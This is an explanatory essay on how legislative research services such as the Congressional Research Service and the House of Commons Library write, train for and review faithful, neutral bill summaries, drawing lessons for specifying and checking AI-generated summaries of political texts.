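# Neutral and Faithful AI Summaries of Political Texts: Lessons from Legislative Research Services

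## What bill summaries are, and what faithful and neutral mean

A bill is a proposal for a new law, or for a change to an existing one, that a member puts before a legislature. A bill summary, also called a digest, is a short account of what one dated version of a bill would do. In many legislatures, a nonpartisan office called a legislative research service explains bills and supplies research and summaries to all members. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) does this for the United States Congress, and the House of Commons Library does it for British MPs. Their readers disagree about many of the texts and have good reason to notice a loaded word or a missing clause. These offices' experience is therefore useful to anyone who wants an AI language model to summarise political documents fairly.

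### Why bills are hard to read

As Barbara Perkins remarks in the Library of Congress' *A Congress.gov Interview with Barbara Perkins, Head, Legislative Analysis and Services Section* (2024), lawyers write legislation for other lawyers, yet it affects everyone. Length is part of the difficulty. The CRS guide *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2021) cites a count by *The Economist* in which the average bill passed by Congress grew from two and a half pages in 1948 to 20 pages by 2013.

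How hard a bill is to understand depends more on its form than its length. A freestanding bill sets out its rules in its own sections. An amendatory bill changes an existing law through instructions to strike some words and insert others, so a reader who has only the bill sees the changes without the law they apply to. Killion notes that readers sometimes have to mark up a copy of the existing statute to find out what a bill would do to it.

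H.R. 1078 shows how hard it can be to tell what a bill does from its text alone. The version that the House Committee on Financial Services reported in *Respect State Housing Laws Act* (2026) has one operative sentence, which amends section 4024 of the CARES Act (the pandemic relief law of March 2020) "by striking subsection (c)". The sentence doesn't mention landlords or tenants, so readers have to look up subsection (c) to learn that the bill would repeal a rule requiring landlords of federally assisted or federally backed housing to give tenants 30 days' notice before making them leave.

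Bills also change as they move through Congress. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) describes the usual points of change in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025): a committee votes on amendments, the full chamber may amend the bill again, and the House and Senate must then agree on identical text. The Government Publishing Office lists more than fifty kinds of version in *Congressional Bills*, from "introduced" through "engrossed" (as passed by one chamber) to "enrolled" (as passed by both). One type of amendment replaces the whole text, sometimes with something entirely different, while the bill number stays the same. An accurate summary can therefore become inaccurate when the bill is amended. An archived Library of Congress help page explains that CRS analysts write a new summary after each major action and label each one with the date and version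 of the text it describes.

### Who writes the summaries

In July 1914 President Woodrow Wilson approved $25,000 for legislative reference, and two days later the Librarian of Congress, Herbert Putnam, set up the Legislative Reference Service, which later became CRS. *CRS at 100* (Langley, 2014) describes a small staff who supplied reference information to members. In the 1930s Congress directed the service to publish a digest of public bills. The Library of Congress' *Spring Remote Project*, a note on work to put the older summaries online, gives 1935 as the starting year.

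The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 gave the Congressional Research Service (CRS) its present name and a much wider job. Section 166 of Title 2 of the U.S. Code now requires CRS to help committees, on request, judge whether a proposal is advisable and estimate its probable results. It also keeps a duty that was already law before 1970, "to prepare summaries and digests of bills and resolutions of a public general nature". This duty covers public bills introduced in either chamber and does not depend on a request. CRS must perform it, like all its duties, "without partisan bias". The statute does not specify the length or content of the summaries, so CRS has set its own rules.

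Perkins's section, a small team of legislative analysts, writes the summaries in plain English for members of Congress, their staff and anyone else who opens Congress.gov. CRS reported about 6,500 bill summaries for fiscal year 2024, according to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*. The same piece describes congressional staff as so pressed for time that few will search several websites for an answer. Many readers probably read only the summary of a bill.

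### One invented bill, four summaries

Suppose that an existing law, the Rental Housing Act, forbids a landlord to evict a tenant until 30 days after giving notice. A member introduces this bill (both the law and the bill are inventions):

> (a) Section 12(b) of the Rental Housing Act is amended by striking "30 days" and inserting "10 days".
>
> (b) Subsection (a) does not apply to a landlord who owns fewer than five dwelling units.
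>
> (c) Subsection (a) takes effect on 1 January and ceases to have effect three years after that date.

Here is a summary that a careful analyst might write:

> The bill reduces the eviction notice that landlords must give tenants from 30 days to 10, except that landlords with fewer than five units must still give 30 days. The change takes effect on 1 January and expires after three years.

This sentence is faithful because the text it summarises supports everything in it. It is also neutral because its wording, selection and emphasis favour no side, so a tenants' union and a landlords' association could both hand it to their members.

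The next one is just as faithful.

> The bill strips renters of 20 of the 30 days' warning they now get before eviction, sparing only those whose landlords own fewer than five units. It takes effect on 1 January and lapses three years later.

The arithmetic, the exception and both dates are correct. But "strips" and "sparing only" make the bill sound harmful, and a writer on the other side could make it sound beneficial with "frees larger landlords from 20 days of a 30-day wait". Slant is a measurable lean towards one side in wording, selection or emphasis. Verbs like "strips" are easy to replace. Contested terms, whose use signals a side, such as "unborn human being" or "illegal alien", are harder to handle because the bill itself may contain them. The writer then has to choose between the bill's own wording and more neutral wording.

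A third summary has no such colouring:

> Under the bill, a landlord with fewer than five units must give a tenant 10 days' notice before eviction, down from 30. Larger landlords must still give 30 days. The change takes effect on 1 January and expires after three years.

It is false because it reverses the exception, giving small landlords the short notice period and large ones the long one. A reviewer who looks only for loaded language will pass it, and nothing in it prompts a hurried reader to doubt it, which arguably makes it the most dangerous of the four. A claim-level check, which splits the summary into single statements and compares each with the source, catches the error. The statement "Landlords with fewer than five units may give 10 days' notice" clearly contradicts subsection (b).

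The last summary would get through a check of that kind:

> The bill reduces the notice required before eviction from 30 days to 10, beginning on 1 January.

Subsection (a) supports the numbers and subsection (c) supports the date, but a reader will conclude that the change is permanent and reaches every tenant. This is material omission, which means leaving out a provision that would change a reader's understanding of what the text does. Omitting the expiry date is particularly bad because, as Killion explains, a law stays in force until Congress amends or repeals it, unless its text provides otherwise. Readers who see no end date will assume there isn't one, as is usually the case.

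Every summary leaves something out, so somebody has to choose what to keep. The House of Commons Library's *Editorial policy* says that briefing authors and the Library's Director of Research make that decision. A summary can omit a bill's short title without harm, but omitting the small-landlord exception changes who the bill appears to cover. Competent people will disagree about many provisions between these extremes, so material omission is harder to judge than a false statement or most loaded words.

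### Faithful to what?

Faithfulness is a relation between a summary and its source. It does not guarantee truth, and a true statement may be unfaithful.

A summary can be faithful to its source and still be wrong. In the committee report on H.R. 1078, the majority of the House Committee on Financial Services wrote that Congress enacted the CARES Act under the Biden administration. Congress passed that law in March 2020, and President Trump signed it, as the minority pointed out in the same document. A faithful summary of the majority's text could repeat the false claim. Attribution ("the majority states that...") protects the writer, but a reader who doesn't know the history would still be misinformed.

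The minority's evidence provides an example of the opposite case. They cite a federal housing department estimate that 30-day notices for unpaid rent prevent between 1,600 and 4,900 evictions a year. Someone who summarised the invented landlord bill and added that it would lead to more evictions might well be right, but the addition would be unfaithful because the bill contains no such forecast. The forecast belongs in the analytic work that Congress gave CRS in 1970, with evidence and a margin of error.

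### Nonpartisan, objective, balanced, impartial

Official descriptions tend not to distinguish between these words. The Congressional Research Service's *Policy and Legislative Research for Congressional Staff* (2019) describes Congress's support agencies as "nonpartisan, objective, and impartial" without defining any of the three terms. In Britain, a researcher complained to a House of Commons committee in 2025 that parliament often assumes impartiality without defining it (*Submission to the Modernisation Committee’s Inquiry*). The words mean different things, and a piece of writing can satisfy one and fail another.

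*Nonpartisan* describes the writer's role, which is to serve all parties alike. For CRS, the U.S. Code requires the Librarian of Congress, who appoints its staff, to do so without regard to political affiliation. This does not guarantee that any particular sentence is neutral, since an official with no party ties can still write "strips renters". The House of Commons Library's *Parliamentary Research Handbook* (2017), a guide for officials who do research in parliaments, even allows that a confidential reply to an MP might contain only the arguments in favour of a policy, if the MP asked for that. The service stays nonpartisan because an MP on the other side can ask for the opposite. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service* (2013), Richard Grimmett, a former CRS specialist, similarly wrote that the 1970 Act forbids partisan bias but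 does not require CRS's work to be neutral. That reading became one side of a long argument inside the agency.

*Objectivity* means following the evidence, even to a conclusion that one side dislikes. It can conflict with neutrality, as it does with H.R. 1078. The committee's majority holds that the 30-day notice rule expired in July 2020 and remains in the statute only because of a drafting error. The minority holds that the rule is in force and that the bill would take a protection away from families. The Congressional Research Service's *CARES Act Eviction Notice Requirements* (2026) states that the rule remains in effect, that most courts to consider the point have found no time limit in it, and that the Iowa Supreme Court decided the other way. This helps the minority's case, but it is also what a member about to vote most needs to know. An analyst who cared only about avoiding sides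 could have simply written that the bill "strikes a notice provision", which nobody could attack but which would tell the reader very little.

Sponsors' accounts of what Congress meant are an unsafe guide here. Killion explains that a court may give effect to clear statutory language even if it looks unintended, and will not simply presume a drafting mistake. The historian Thomas Haskell made the same distinction for scholarship in general. According to a review in Books and Culture, he held that historians who fall short of neutrality can still pursue objectivity.

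*Balance* means giving reasonable weight to the main competing views, which is seldom equal weight. On climate change, the House of Commons Library tells researchers to acknowledge the minority of politicians who reject the evidence, without giving them undue prominence. Balance also can't be measured by counting lines. The CRS analysts spent several paragraphs on the Iowa ruling because the court had answered the earlier decisions in detail, and they told readers plainly that it was an outlier. Balance is barely an issue in a one-sentence bill summary, since a bill's operative text contains commands and no debate. It starts to matter once a writer reports what people think of the bill or what effects it might have.

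The British services call the whole standard *impartiality*. In the handbook, it covers careful and unemotive language, reasonable weight for different sides, and caution about drawing conclusions on controversial matters. The editors concede that complete impartiality in the eyes of every user is probably impossible, and that giving voice to all opinions can conflict with being authoritative. Impartiality works well as a professional ideal but is too broad to be a good test, because a briefing can pass on wording and fail on balance, and a single verdict of "impartial" or "not impartial" doesn't show where it failed.

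A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text one small piece at a time by predicting each piece from what came before. Further training on sample answers and people's ratings gives the model consistent habits in what it includes and how it words it, while written instructions supplied with a request ("include every exception and expiry date") guide the particular summary. To reliably get the careful sentence about the landlord bill rather than one of the other three, a developer needs a specification, which is a written statement of how the model should behave that is precise enough to test against.

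## The written rules of legislative research services

Legislative research services already have something like specifications, written for human analysts. Some are a few sentences on a website, and one is a handbook of more than a hundred pages. Published rules show what an office intends, but they are weak evidence of what its staff do, because an office can miss its own rule when it is busy, and no court enforces these rules as courts do for some ballot summaries. The rules are still useful to someone writing instructions for a model, because they show how much of a fair summary experienced people managed to put into words and where they fell back on vague terms like "objectively".

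### The rules for CRS bill summaries

The most detailed public statement of the CRS rules appeared on THOMAS, the website that preceded Congress.gov. There the Library of Congress described a two-stage process. When a member introduces a bill, CRS analysts write an abstract that "objectively describes the measure's most significant provisions" in about 250 words or fewer. Once a committee reports the bill or a chamber passes it, they write a fuller digest that also details the bill's effect on programs and current law. They write further digests after each major action, and a last one if the bill becomes law. The digests carry labels such as "7/26/2002 – Passed House, amended".

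The wording has loosened since then. In the Congress.gov *Glossary*, as it stood in January 2017, unspecified length limits that apply "as a matter of policy" had replaced the figure of 250 words. In its description of the official data file of summaries from the current Congress, the Congressional Research Service says more briefly that a summary describes the most significant provisions and details the effects that the text "may have on current law and federal programs". This description omits the word "objectively" and the distinction between a short abstract and a fuller digest. The omissions may mean very little, since the description of a data file is not a policy document, and Barbara Perkins, who runs the section that writes the summaries, called them "authoritative, nonpartisan" in her interview with the Library of Congress.

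A second reader could check some of these rules in minutes by counting the words in an abstract, looking for the date and version on the label, and seeing whether a new digest appeared after a committee reported the bill. Checking whether a summary covers the "most significant" provisions is much harder. Two careful analysts could pick different provisions from the same 20-page bill, and CRS has published no method for ranking them. These rules don't settle whether a summary of the invented landlord bill must include the exception for small landlords. That bill has only three short subsections, so a summary has room for everything, but the length limit forces analysts to choose what to include from a bill of several hundred pages.

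The "effects" in these rules are legal and administrative, such as the end of a grant program or a shorter notice period. Anyone checking the summary of a bill that amends existing law therefore needs that law as well as the bill.

Someone checking a summary may not have the version of the bill that it describes. The *Glossary* entry warns that analysts write summaries in response to an action by Congress, and that a summary "may not always correspond to a document" that the Government Publishing Office has published. A reader who compares such a summary with the nearest printed version could mistake differences between the two texts for errors in the summary. Anyone who runs a claim-level check on a model's summaries should therefore store the exact text that the model received, since a bill number and a date may not be enough to recover it.

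CRS analysts also have places to put information that doesn't belong in a summary. They can attach a brief note to a bill's record, for example to warn of an anomaly in the text or to explain that the bill has become the vehicle for another, fast-moving measure. They also classify each public bill under one of 32 policy areas and can add any number of terms from a list of about 1,000 subjects. Fixed lists leave an analyst less room for a loaded description, although someone had to choose the wording of the lists. Picking a single policy area can also still take judgment, since a bill on prisoners' medical care could plausibly go under health or crime.

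### The British techniques for impartiality

The House of Commons Library led the work on the *Parliamentary Research Handbook*. Oliver Bennett was the editor and lead author, with contributors from the House of Lords Library, the Commons committee staff and parliament's science office. They wrote it for research officials in other parliaments, so it is advice drawn from British practice and doesn't bind the Library's own researchers. One chapter lists ten techniques for impartiality, some of which a second reader could check much more fully than others.

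| Technique | What the researcher should do | What a second reader could check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful language | Avoid colourful adjectives and contentious phrases such as "the origin of the problem"; question a weak policy instead of condemning it | Most loaded words, one by one | Whether a word is loaded, above all when the bill itself uses it |
| Usefulness to all members | Give each side the arguments it will face, sometimes unasked | Very little without asking members from both sides | Nearly everything |
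| Different sides | Report at least the government and the leading opposition parties; consider pressure groups, academics and business | Whether the required views appear | How much weight each view gets, and which outside groups to include |
| Quotation | Quote where it matters who said what, or where a source is ambiguous | Whether the quotation is exact | Whether it is representative |
| Range of evidence | Use reputable sources, take care with vested interests and state any shortfalls | How many sources there are and who produced them | Which sources are reputable |
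| Citation | Let readers verify any statement | Every citation | Almost nothing |
| Fact and opinion | Separate them where possible | Whether each opinion has a named holder | Statements that mix the two |
| Conclusions | Conclude when evidence is strong or an outcome is very likely or unlikely; otherwise present the evidence | Whether the evidence exists and supports the conclusion | How strong is strong enough |
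| Statistics | Name an interest group as the source of its figures; take care with "typical", "average" and "significant" | Source, arithmetic and adjustment for inflation | Which start and end dates are fair |
| Peer review | Ask colleagues or outside experts to read the work | Whether someone did so | Whether the reader was the right one |

The advice on language, for example, warns a researcher who finds little support for a policy against calling it "unjustified". The researcher should instead point to "evidence to suggest that the proposal will not work". This wording commits the writer to producing evidence, which a reviewer can ask to see, while "unjustified" only expresses disapproval. Even the more careful wording isn't neutral if good evidence also points the other way. But replacing an attitude with a checkable claim is a good habit for any writer, and it is easy to turn into an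 instruction for a model.

The warning about start and end dates matters because a comparison can mislead even when its figures are correct. Suppose a country had 100,000 eviction cases in 2019, 40,000 in 2020 and 80,000 in 2023. One writer reports that cases have doubled since 2020, and another that they have fallen by a fifth since 2019. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will pass both. To catch the slant, the reviewer has to ask why each writer chose that starting year.

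According to one chapter, researchers should avoid the phrase "the most important" because people may disagree about what is. According to another, a summary should cover only the most important issues. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but a researcher who follows both ranks the provisions without telling readers. The CRS analyst who looks for the "most significant" provisions is in the same position. Slant is probably hardest to notice in the choice of what to include, and the written rules give the least help with that choice.

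Under the rules for summaries at the front of a briefing, a summary should make sense without the main text, run to a paragraph or two for a short briefing and a page or two at most for a long one, and leave out detailed references to sources. It can omit the references because they appear in the main text a few pages later. A model's summary often has no accompanying main text, so it has to cite the relevant sections of the bill if readers are to verify it.

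### Where impartiality and authority collide

Bennett and his colleagues attribute the limits of impartiality to the highly political setting in which researchers work, where members can use any briefing to support a party's case. Even a perfectly fair sentence can help one side, so neither a complaint from one side nor the absence of complaints proves much on its own about whether a briefing is impartial.

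For cases where voicing all opinions conflicts with being authoritative, they provide a small chart with evidence on one axis and controversy on the other. Researchers can generally draw strong conclusions where the evidence is good and the subject is uncontroversial. Researchers should take most care where the subject is controversial and the evidence is poor, and may then simply set out the evidence and the arguments. They write that "being impartial does not mean being boring", and their list of things that usually allow a strong conclusion includes the usefulness of a study, inconsistency in a position, missing evidence and the possible impacts of a proposal.

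The chart is least helpful for a subject that is controversial and has good evidence. A researcher guided only by caution would tend to list opinions, but the handbook has a separate warning against "false balance", in which a view outside the mainstream gets equal space just to make the text look balanced. It also has an instruction to reflect the mainstream consensus on scientific questions. That instruction is clear enough when a consensus exists, but much less clear for the effects of a housing or tax policy, on which economists may be split.

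Evidence cannot settle some disputes. The handbook's examples include abortion and animal experiments, where people start from incompatible values. In such cases, researchers should set out the different views, and direct quotation is often better than paraphrase because it keeps each side's reasons in its own words. They should also watch for arguments that look factual but depend on a value judgement about which facts matter.

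### What a British briefing on a bill contains

The handbook's chapter on legislation lists the contents of a briefing, which researchers may reorder. The briefing starts with basic facts: the bill's name, who is responsible for it, where it would apply and when parliament will consider it. It then briefly explains what the bill seeks to do, why its sponsors introduced it, and what earlier laws, reviews or attempts at legislation achieved, before going through the provisions in more detail. Next, it gives the views of the government, the opposition and other interested groups, attributing each view to whoever holds it so that readers don't take it for the researcher's own. The remaining items are international comparisons, statistics and explanations of technical terms. If no conclusion is possible, the briefing can end with what happens to the bill next.

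Most of this would be easy to turn into a checklist, but one instruction is harder. When time is short, as it usually is, researchers are told to describe the bill in general terms and concentrate their analysis on its more controversial or difficult parts. This is sensible for members preparing for a debate, but it ties emphasis to political attention. A provision that nobody has noticed yet can be the one that most needs explaining, and a writer who follows the controversy will give it a line at most. CRS analysts are supposed to select by significance, so they at least have a reason to include it.

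The list of comments that interested groups might make is also a good set of questions about a bill's effects. Will the policy work? Would another method achieve the same aim? What would happen without the law? Would the law fall more heavily on some people than on others? A researcher who asks these questions about every bill is less likely to examine one party's bills more harshly than another's.

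The House of Commons Library has a much shorter *Editorial policy* for its own publications. On politically controversial topics, its briefings "often include a variety of views and sources". The word "often" leaves authors free to decide when a topic needs this variety, so a briefing with only one view doesn't necessarily breach the policy. The Library aims to publish briefings on all major government bills and the top private members' bills (bills from members who are not ministers) before second reading, the first main debate on a bill. It promises to correct factual errors, but doesn't always discuss its content with members of the public who disagree with it.

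The policy also defines the date on a briefing as the day of the paper's last significant amendment. Authors can fix typing errors or broken links without changing it. The label on a CRS summary, by contrast, ties the summary to one version of the bill. A briefing could have a recent date and still describe clauses that parliament has since changed. The handbook partly addresses this by suggesting that authors point out amendments to a bill when they write during its passage through parliament.

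### Every version, and advice to read the bill

The Minnesota House Research Department has served all members of the state's lower house since 1967, and its stated goal is to provide "credible, accurate, and useful" information. Its analysts both draft and summarise bills and amendments. Drafting probably helps them understand what a provision is for, but someone who knows what a drafter meant may fail to notice that the text means something else.

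According to its *Bill Summaries* page, the Minnesota House Research Department writes new versions of a summary to reflect amendments adopted in committee or on the floor, and keeps the old versions available. Readers can therefore see how the bill changed, and reviewers can check each summary against the text it was written for. The department also strongly suggests that people read the bill's own language "rather than relying entirely on information in the summary". This is sound advice, but the people who most need a summary are those who can't easily read the bill, so the summary still has to be accurate.

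Minnesota's analysts generally summarise only bills that have a public hearing scheduled. CRS has a duty to cover public bills generally, and the Commons Library concentrates on major government bills. Choosing which bills to cover is also a form of selection. A rule based on scheduled hearings treats every sponsor alike, but whoever schedules the hearings has some influence over which ideas get a plain-English explanation.

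H.R. 1078, the bill to repeal the 30-day eviction notice rule, shows why rules about summarizing new versions of a bill are hard to check from outside. The House Committee on Financial Services reported an amended text on 25 February 2026. On 16 March, OurCongress, a website that republishes official data, still showed only the CRS summary of the text introduced a year earlier. The site may have lagged behind CRS, and the committee had made only minor and technical edits, so readers probably lost nothing. But although CRS promises in its published rules to write a fuller digest after a committee reports a bill, it sets no deadline, so an outsider who sees that the digest is missing can't tell whether it is late.

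### Describing the text or reporting the sides

These rules set out two ways to describe a bill neutrally. CRS bill summaries describe only what the bill would do. Commons Library briefings also report what each side says about the bill. H.R. 1078 is a good test of both, because the parties dispute whether the rule it would repeal is still in force and what the repeal would do to tenants.

CRS summarized the introduced bill in one sentence. In the version OurCongress reproduces, CRS writes that the bill "eliminates a provision" requiring landlords of federally assisted or federally backed housing to give 30 days' notice before they "may begin eviction proceedings". The summary mentions no party, forecast or motive.

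"Eliminates" was a good choice. In the bill as introduced, the operative section is headed "Clarification", which suits the view that the notice rule lapsed in 2020 and that Congress would only be removing outdated text. But the bill's long title describes its purpose as removing "a requirement on lessors". Copying a source's words is a safe way to stay faithful to it, but the resulting summary may not be neutral. An analyst who wrote that the bill "clarifies" the CARES Act would have quoted it accurately while adopting its supporters' argument.

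The rest of the sentence shows that description also involves interpretation. Under the statute, a landlord may not "require the tenant to vacate" until 30 days after giving notice. Whether the landlord may go to court during those 30 days is a separate question. According to the Congressional Research Service's report on the notice rule, most courts that have considered the question make landlords wait, but the Virginia Court of Appeals held in 2024 that filing a case only starts the process and doesn't break the rule. The bill summary therefore presents the usual reading of the law as if it were the text. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the same bill kept closer to the statute, calling the rule a requirement for "a 30-day notice to vacate".

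Most courts have also held that the rule covers only evictions for unpaid rent. The summary omits this limit, as does the subsection the bill would strike. So in one sentence the analyst followed the courts on one point and the statutory text on another. Neither choice obviously favours landlords or tenants, and a summary this short can't explain three lines of case law. Still, a checker with only the bill would have missed all of this, and one with the statute would have caught the wording about proceedings but not the unpaid-rent limit.

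A summary in the second design might read:

> The bill would repeal the rule that landlords of federally assisted or federally backed housing must give tenants 30 days' notice to vacate. The committee's majority says the rule expired in July 2020 and remains in the statute because of a drafting error. The minority says it is still in force and protects renters.

This version is more useful to someone who wants to know why the bill is controversial. It attributes every claim and gives each side one sentence. But a reader would think the status of the rule is only a matter of party opinion, which is the false balance that the British handbook warns about. One more sentence would fix this: "Most courts to rule on the question have found no time limit, but the Iowa Supreme Court disagreed." Adding that sentence takes legal research, and a new ruling could make it out of date even if the bill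 stays the same.

The writer also has to decide who the sides are. The British minimum of government and opposition doesn't fully fit Congress, where individual members sponsor bills. The committee approved this bill by 29 votes to 22, but its sponsors included two Democrats, Vicente Gonzalez of Texas and Darren Soto of Florida, so "Republicans say" and "Democrats say" would be slightly inaccurate. "The majority" and "the minority" are better labels for the committee's published arguments, though they leave out the tenant advocates and housing industry groups whose positions CRS reports.

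The likely effects are even harder to summarize neutrally. The minority cites the federal housing department's estimate of how many evictions notice prevents. The majority complains of "wasteful litigation and regulatory confusion", but gives no figure for either in its statement of why the bill is needed. If a writer gives each side one sentence, the minority's will include a figure and the majority's won't, which may look like slant towards the minority. Omitting the figure for balance would be worse. The British handbook allows a researcher to state plainly that a policy's proponents have offered little or no quantified case for it. That seems right here, provided the writer applies the same test to the minority's claims.

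Description is the better default for a short bill summary. A second reader can check it against the bill and the law it amends, and it goes out of date mainly when one of those changes. But it can hide a dispute about what the law means, as the CRS sentence did, so it needs a brief flag where courts or parties disagree about the existing law. The arguments fit better in a separate piece with its own sources, which is roughly how CRS divides the work between its bill summaries and its longer reports. A specification for a model should state whether to include the arguments, because "Summarise this bill neutrally" could be read either way. One model might describe only the repeal while another added two paragraphs of argument, and there is good precedent for both.

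## How summary writers are trained, reviewed and audited

Written rules leave the hardest choices to the summary writer, so legislative research services also train their writers and ask colleagues to check drafts. Accounts of training and review are good evidence of which mistakes a service tries to catch, but finding out how many it misses requires someone to check published summaries and count the errors.

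### Learning the job

The House of Commons Library includes a checklist of skills in its *Parliamentary Research Handbook*. Researchers go through it, mark the gaps in their knowledge and discuss them with a manager. The long list covers spreadsheets and calendar appointments as well as understanding legislation, finding useful information in large documents, writing summaries and editing. Impartiality shares one line with balance and confidentiality. Researchers should also know where their office keeps drafts and finished papers, and how to get back to an earlier version. This matters because someone who summarises the wrong version of a bill can make many errors even if they read it correctly.

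To fill the gaps, Oliver Bennett and his colleagues suggest finding a mentor, shadowing another team or reading colleagues' work. Learning from examples probably suits judgements that are hard to write down, such as whether a minor exception belongs in a short summary. But a researcher who learns this way also picks up the office's habits, including any slant that everyone there shares. A model trained on the office's past summaries could pick up the same slant.

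In written answers to a House subcommittee, the Congressional Research Service (CRS, 2023) described a two-day orientation, a mentoring program for new staff and a guide to the training that analysts and attorneys complete in their first year. It also offers three-day courses called "Critical Thinking and Effective Writing" and "Reviewing Others' Writing". The second is sensible, since a good writer may be a poor judge of other people's drafts. CRS mentioned no course on writing bill summaries. The subcommittee had asked about staff complaints that training was ad hoc. CRS rejected that description, but reported that only 67.8% of respondents in a recent staff survey agreed that they received the training they needed.

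The legislative analysts who write those summaries have varied backgrounds. In a job notice, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) asks for specialised knowledge of several subjects, such as criminal and environmental law, and a comprehensive understanding of how Congress works. Barbara Perkins, who leads the section, told the Library of Congress that she went to law school and then worked for a New York firm. Brandon Toth joined in 2019 after several years in public policy and issue advocacy for nonprofit organisations. In a staff profile in the Library of Congress' *Congress.gov* (2022), he writes that his summaries must follow the bill's text and still make sense to a wide public. A former advocate who has written loaded phrases may be quick to spot them. Because CRS must ignore political affiliation when it hires, it can't pair a Republican analyst with a Democratic reviewer and has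 to rely on professional habits instead. A company that tests a model's summaries doesn't have this restriction and can recruit reviewers from both sides.

### Managing one's own bias

Training can't remove a researcher's opinions. In a page of advice on managing them, Bennett and his colleagues describe four kinds of bias. Confirmation bias leads people to select and remember evidence that supports their beliefs, and to check it less strictly than evidence that contradicts them. The backfire effect occurs when contrary evidence strengthens a belief. The halo effect is a tendency to over-generalise good qualities, so a researcher who admires an expert's work on housing might trust that expert too readily on tax. People with a bias blind spot underestimate how biased they are.

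The practical advice is more useful than the list. Researchers should worry if they have strong feelings before they see the evidence, or if their opinion never changes as they work through it. Reading a speech's transcript is safer than watching the video, because a good speaker can make a weak argument persuasive. Committee researchers should read all the evidence at the start of an inquiry and again later, in case they dismissed something important the first time. Anyone who has relied on only two or three sources should ask whether they could justify that choice if someone complained.

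Most of this depends on researchers noticing their own bias, and those with the largest blind spots are the least likely to notice. Bennett and his colleagues also suggest that researchers tell a reviewer which passages touch on their strong views. This shows the reviewer where to look, but only if the researcher recognizes the bias and is willing to admit it. A reviewer should therefore check for slant even when the researcher has flagged nothing.

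They also warn that a researcher who always follows the same pattern may miss key information. This conflicts with the case for asking the same questions about every bill. A reasonable compromise is to treat the fixed questions as a minimum and then look for whatever is unusual about the bill. It is easy to include the fixed questions in a model's instructions, but harder to get the model to reliably identify an odd provision that no question covers.

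### Four steps, preferably with different people

The House of Commons Library divides quality control into self-review, peer review, editing and proofreading. Authors review their own work first, if possible after leaving it for a day or two, because someone who has spent weeks on a subject finds it hard to read the briefing as a member new to the subject would. A peer reviewer then considers whether the briefing is impartial, balanced and accurate. Colleagues from other fields can judge its structure and fairness, while those who know the subject can also check the facts. For some briefings, the author asks an academic or someone at a civil society organisation to look for factual errors, missing viewpoints and weak sources. These outsiders may have political views or interests, so the author tells them that the service keeps editorial control.

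The editor makes the text clearer and more precise. The proofreader checks spelling, grammar and punctuation, and whether the author has cited quotations correctly.

Bennett and his colleagues recommend giving these steps to different people because it is hard to judge a document's content while editing it, and proofreading at the same time can make both checks less effective. Someone fixing the punctuation of "Larger landlords must still give 30 days", for example, has little attention left to check whether the bill says that about larger landlords or small ones. In a busy research service, though, one colleague often does all or most of the checking. Answers to individual members' questions depend mainly on self-review because the deadlines are so short. The Commons Library handled more than 30,000 such questions in 2015.

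The House of Lords Library reviews its briefings in fixed stages before publishing them. The author reviews the draft and passes it to a sub-editor, who checks its accuracy, impartiality and balance and suggests ways to make it clearer. After the author has made changes, an editor reviews the briefing again. The editor is a senior library clerk or the head of research services, depending on the type of briefing. A production assistant then does the final proofreading and formatting checks and publishes it. Everyone agrees the deadline for each stage before the author starts writing, so a late draft is less likely to use up the time for review.

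This chain doesn't fully follow the advice to separate the tasks, since the sub-editor both reviews the content and edits the prose. The second review partly makes up for that. The chain's main strength is that every published briefing must be reviewed, including for impartiality, even if its author doesn't think the subject is sensitive.

A developer can easily separate the tasks with a language model by running one check for unsupported statements, another for missing provisions and a third for loaded wording. But if the same model runs all three checks, it may repeat the same misreading each time, so this doesn't give the full benefit of having different people do them.

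### What the checklist would catch

The House of Commons Library gives reviewers a checklist with three items on impartiality. The text should contain no emotional or opinionated language except in direct quotations, give a range of viewpoints, and draw conclusions only where good evidence supports them.

A reviewer applying the first item to the four summaries of the invented landlord bill would probably flag "strips renters". The summary that reversed the small-landlord exception and the one that left out the exception and the expiry date would both do as well on all three items as the accurate summary. All four would technically fail the second item, which suits longer briefings, because none reports anyone's views.

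The rest of the list covers references, layout, spelling and whether the briefing answers the main questions. A reviewer has to confirm that the author has referenced every piece of information and used good sources, but no item requires the reviewer to open the source and compare it with the draft. Accuracy is part of peer review, so a careful colleague would do this anyway, but a tired one with only the checklist might not. For bill summaries, the list also needs at least a check of each claim against the bill, followed by a search of the bill for exceptions, dates and conditions that the summary omits. Reviewers who read the bill before the summary are probably more likely to notice an omission, because they haven't yet seen which provisions the author thought important.

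When time is short, reviewers should give priority to front pages and summaries, impartiality and balance, and "sense and credibility", because mistakes there may particularly damage the author's reputation. Starting with the summary is right, but the checks that protect the author's reputation can differ from those that protect readers. Readers will complain about a loaded adjective the same day, but they may not notice a reversed exception for months if it sounds sensible. A hurried reviewer of a bill summary should therefore check who the bill covers, what it changes and when, even if that leaves less time to check tone.

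### Who checks a CRS bill summary?

According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), its Editorial and Review Office edits and reviews more than 30 forms of "research products and presentations" before publication or delivery. The office checks them for objectivity, authoritativeness, nonpartisanship, confidentiality, currency, accuracy and clarity. In 2019 testimony to Congress, quoted by First Branch Forecast, the president of the CRS staff union said that peers, supervisors and division managers review the work before it reaches this office, and complained that the process discouraged analysis.

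The Editorial and Review Office at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) probably handles reports but not bill summaries, though CRS doesn't appear to have said so publicly. The office's description doesn't mention summaries, and other CRS documents suggest that summaries have their own reviewers. An archived CRS web page describes a single office that both produced bill summaries and provided quality assurance for reports. In 2023, CRS told the House subcommittee that it had split a later combined office in two, with publishing in one and legislative information in the other. A job notice from before that split asked research assistants to verify information entered in the CRS legislative database and to help ensure that each bill summary went to "the correct reviewer". A more recent notice places the summary writers in an Office of Technology Strategy and Legislative Analysis.

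How the reviewers work is less clear. *Mix and Match*, First Branch Forecast's account of a June 2026 hearing on CRS and AI, says the newsletter's writers know of no public description of the summary workflow. An outsider can't tell whether a second person reads every summary, whether that person also reads the bill, or who decides when analyst and reviewer disagree. CRS does have some account of the process. The Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* reports that the agency's director, Karen Donfried, said at the hearing that it was breaking the workflow into discrete steps. Publishing those steps would take little effort and would help anyone designing a similar process for a model.

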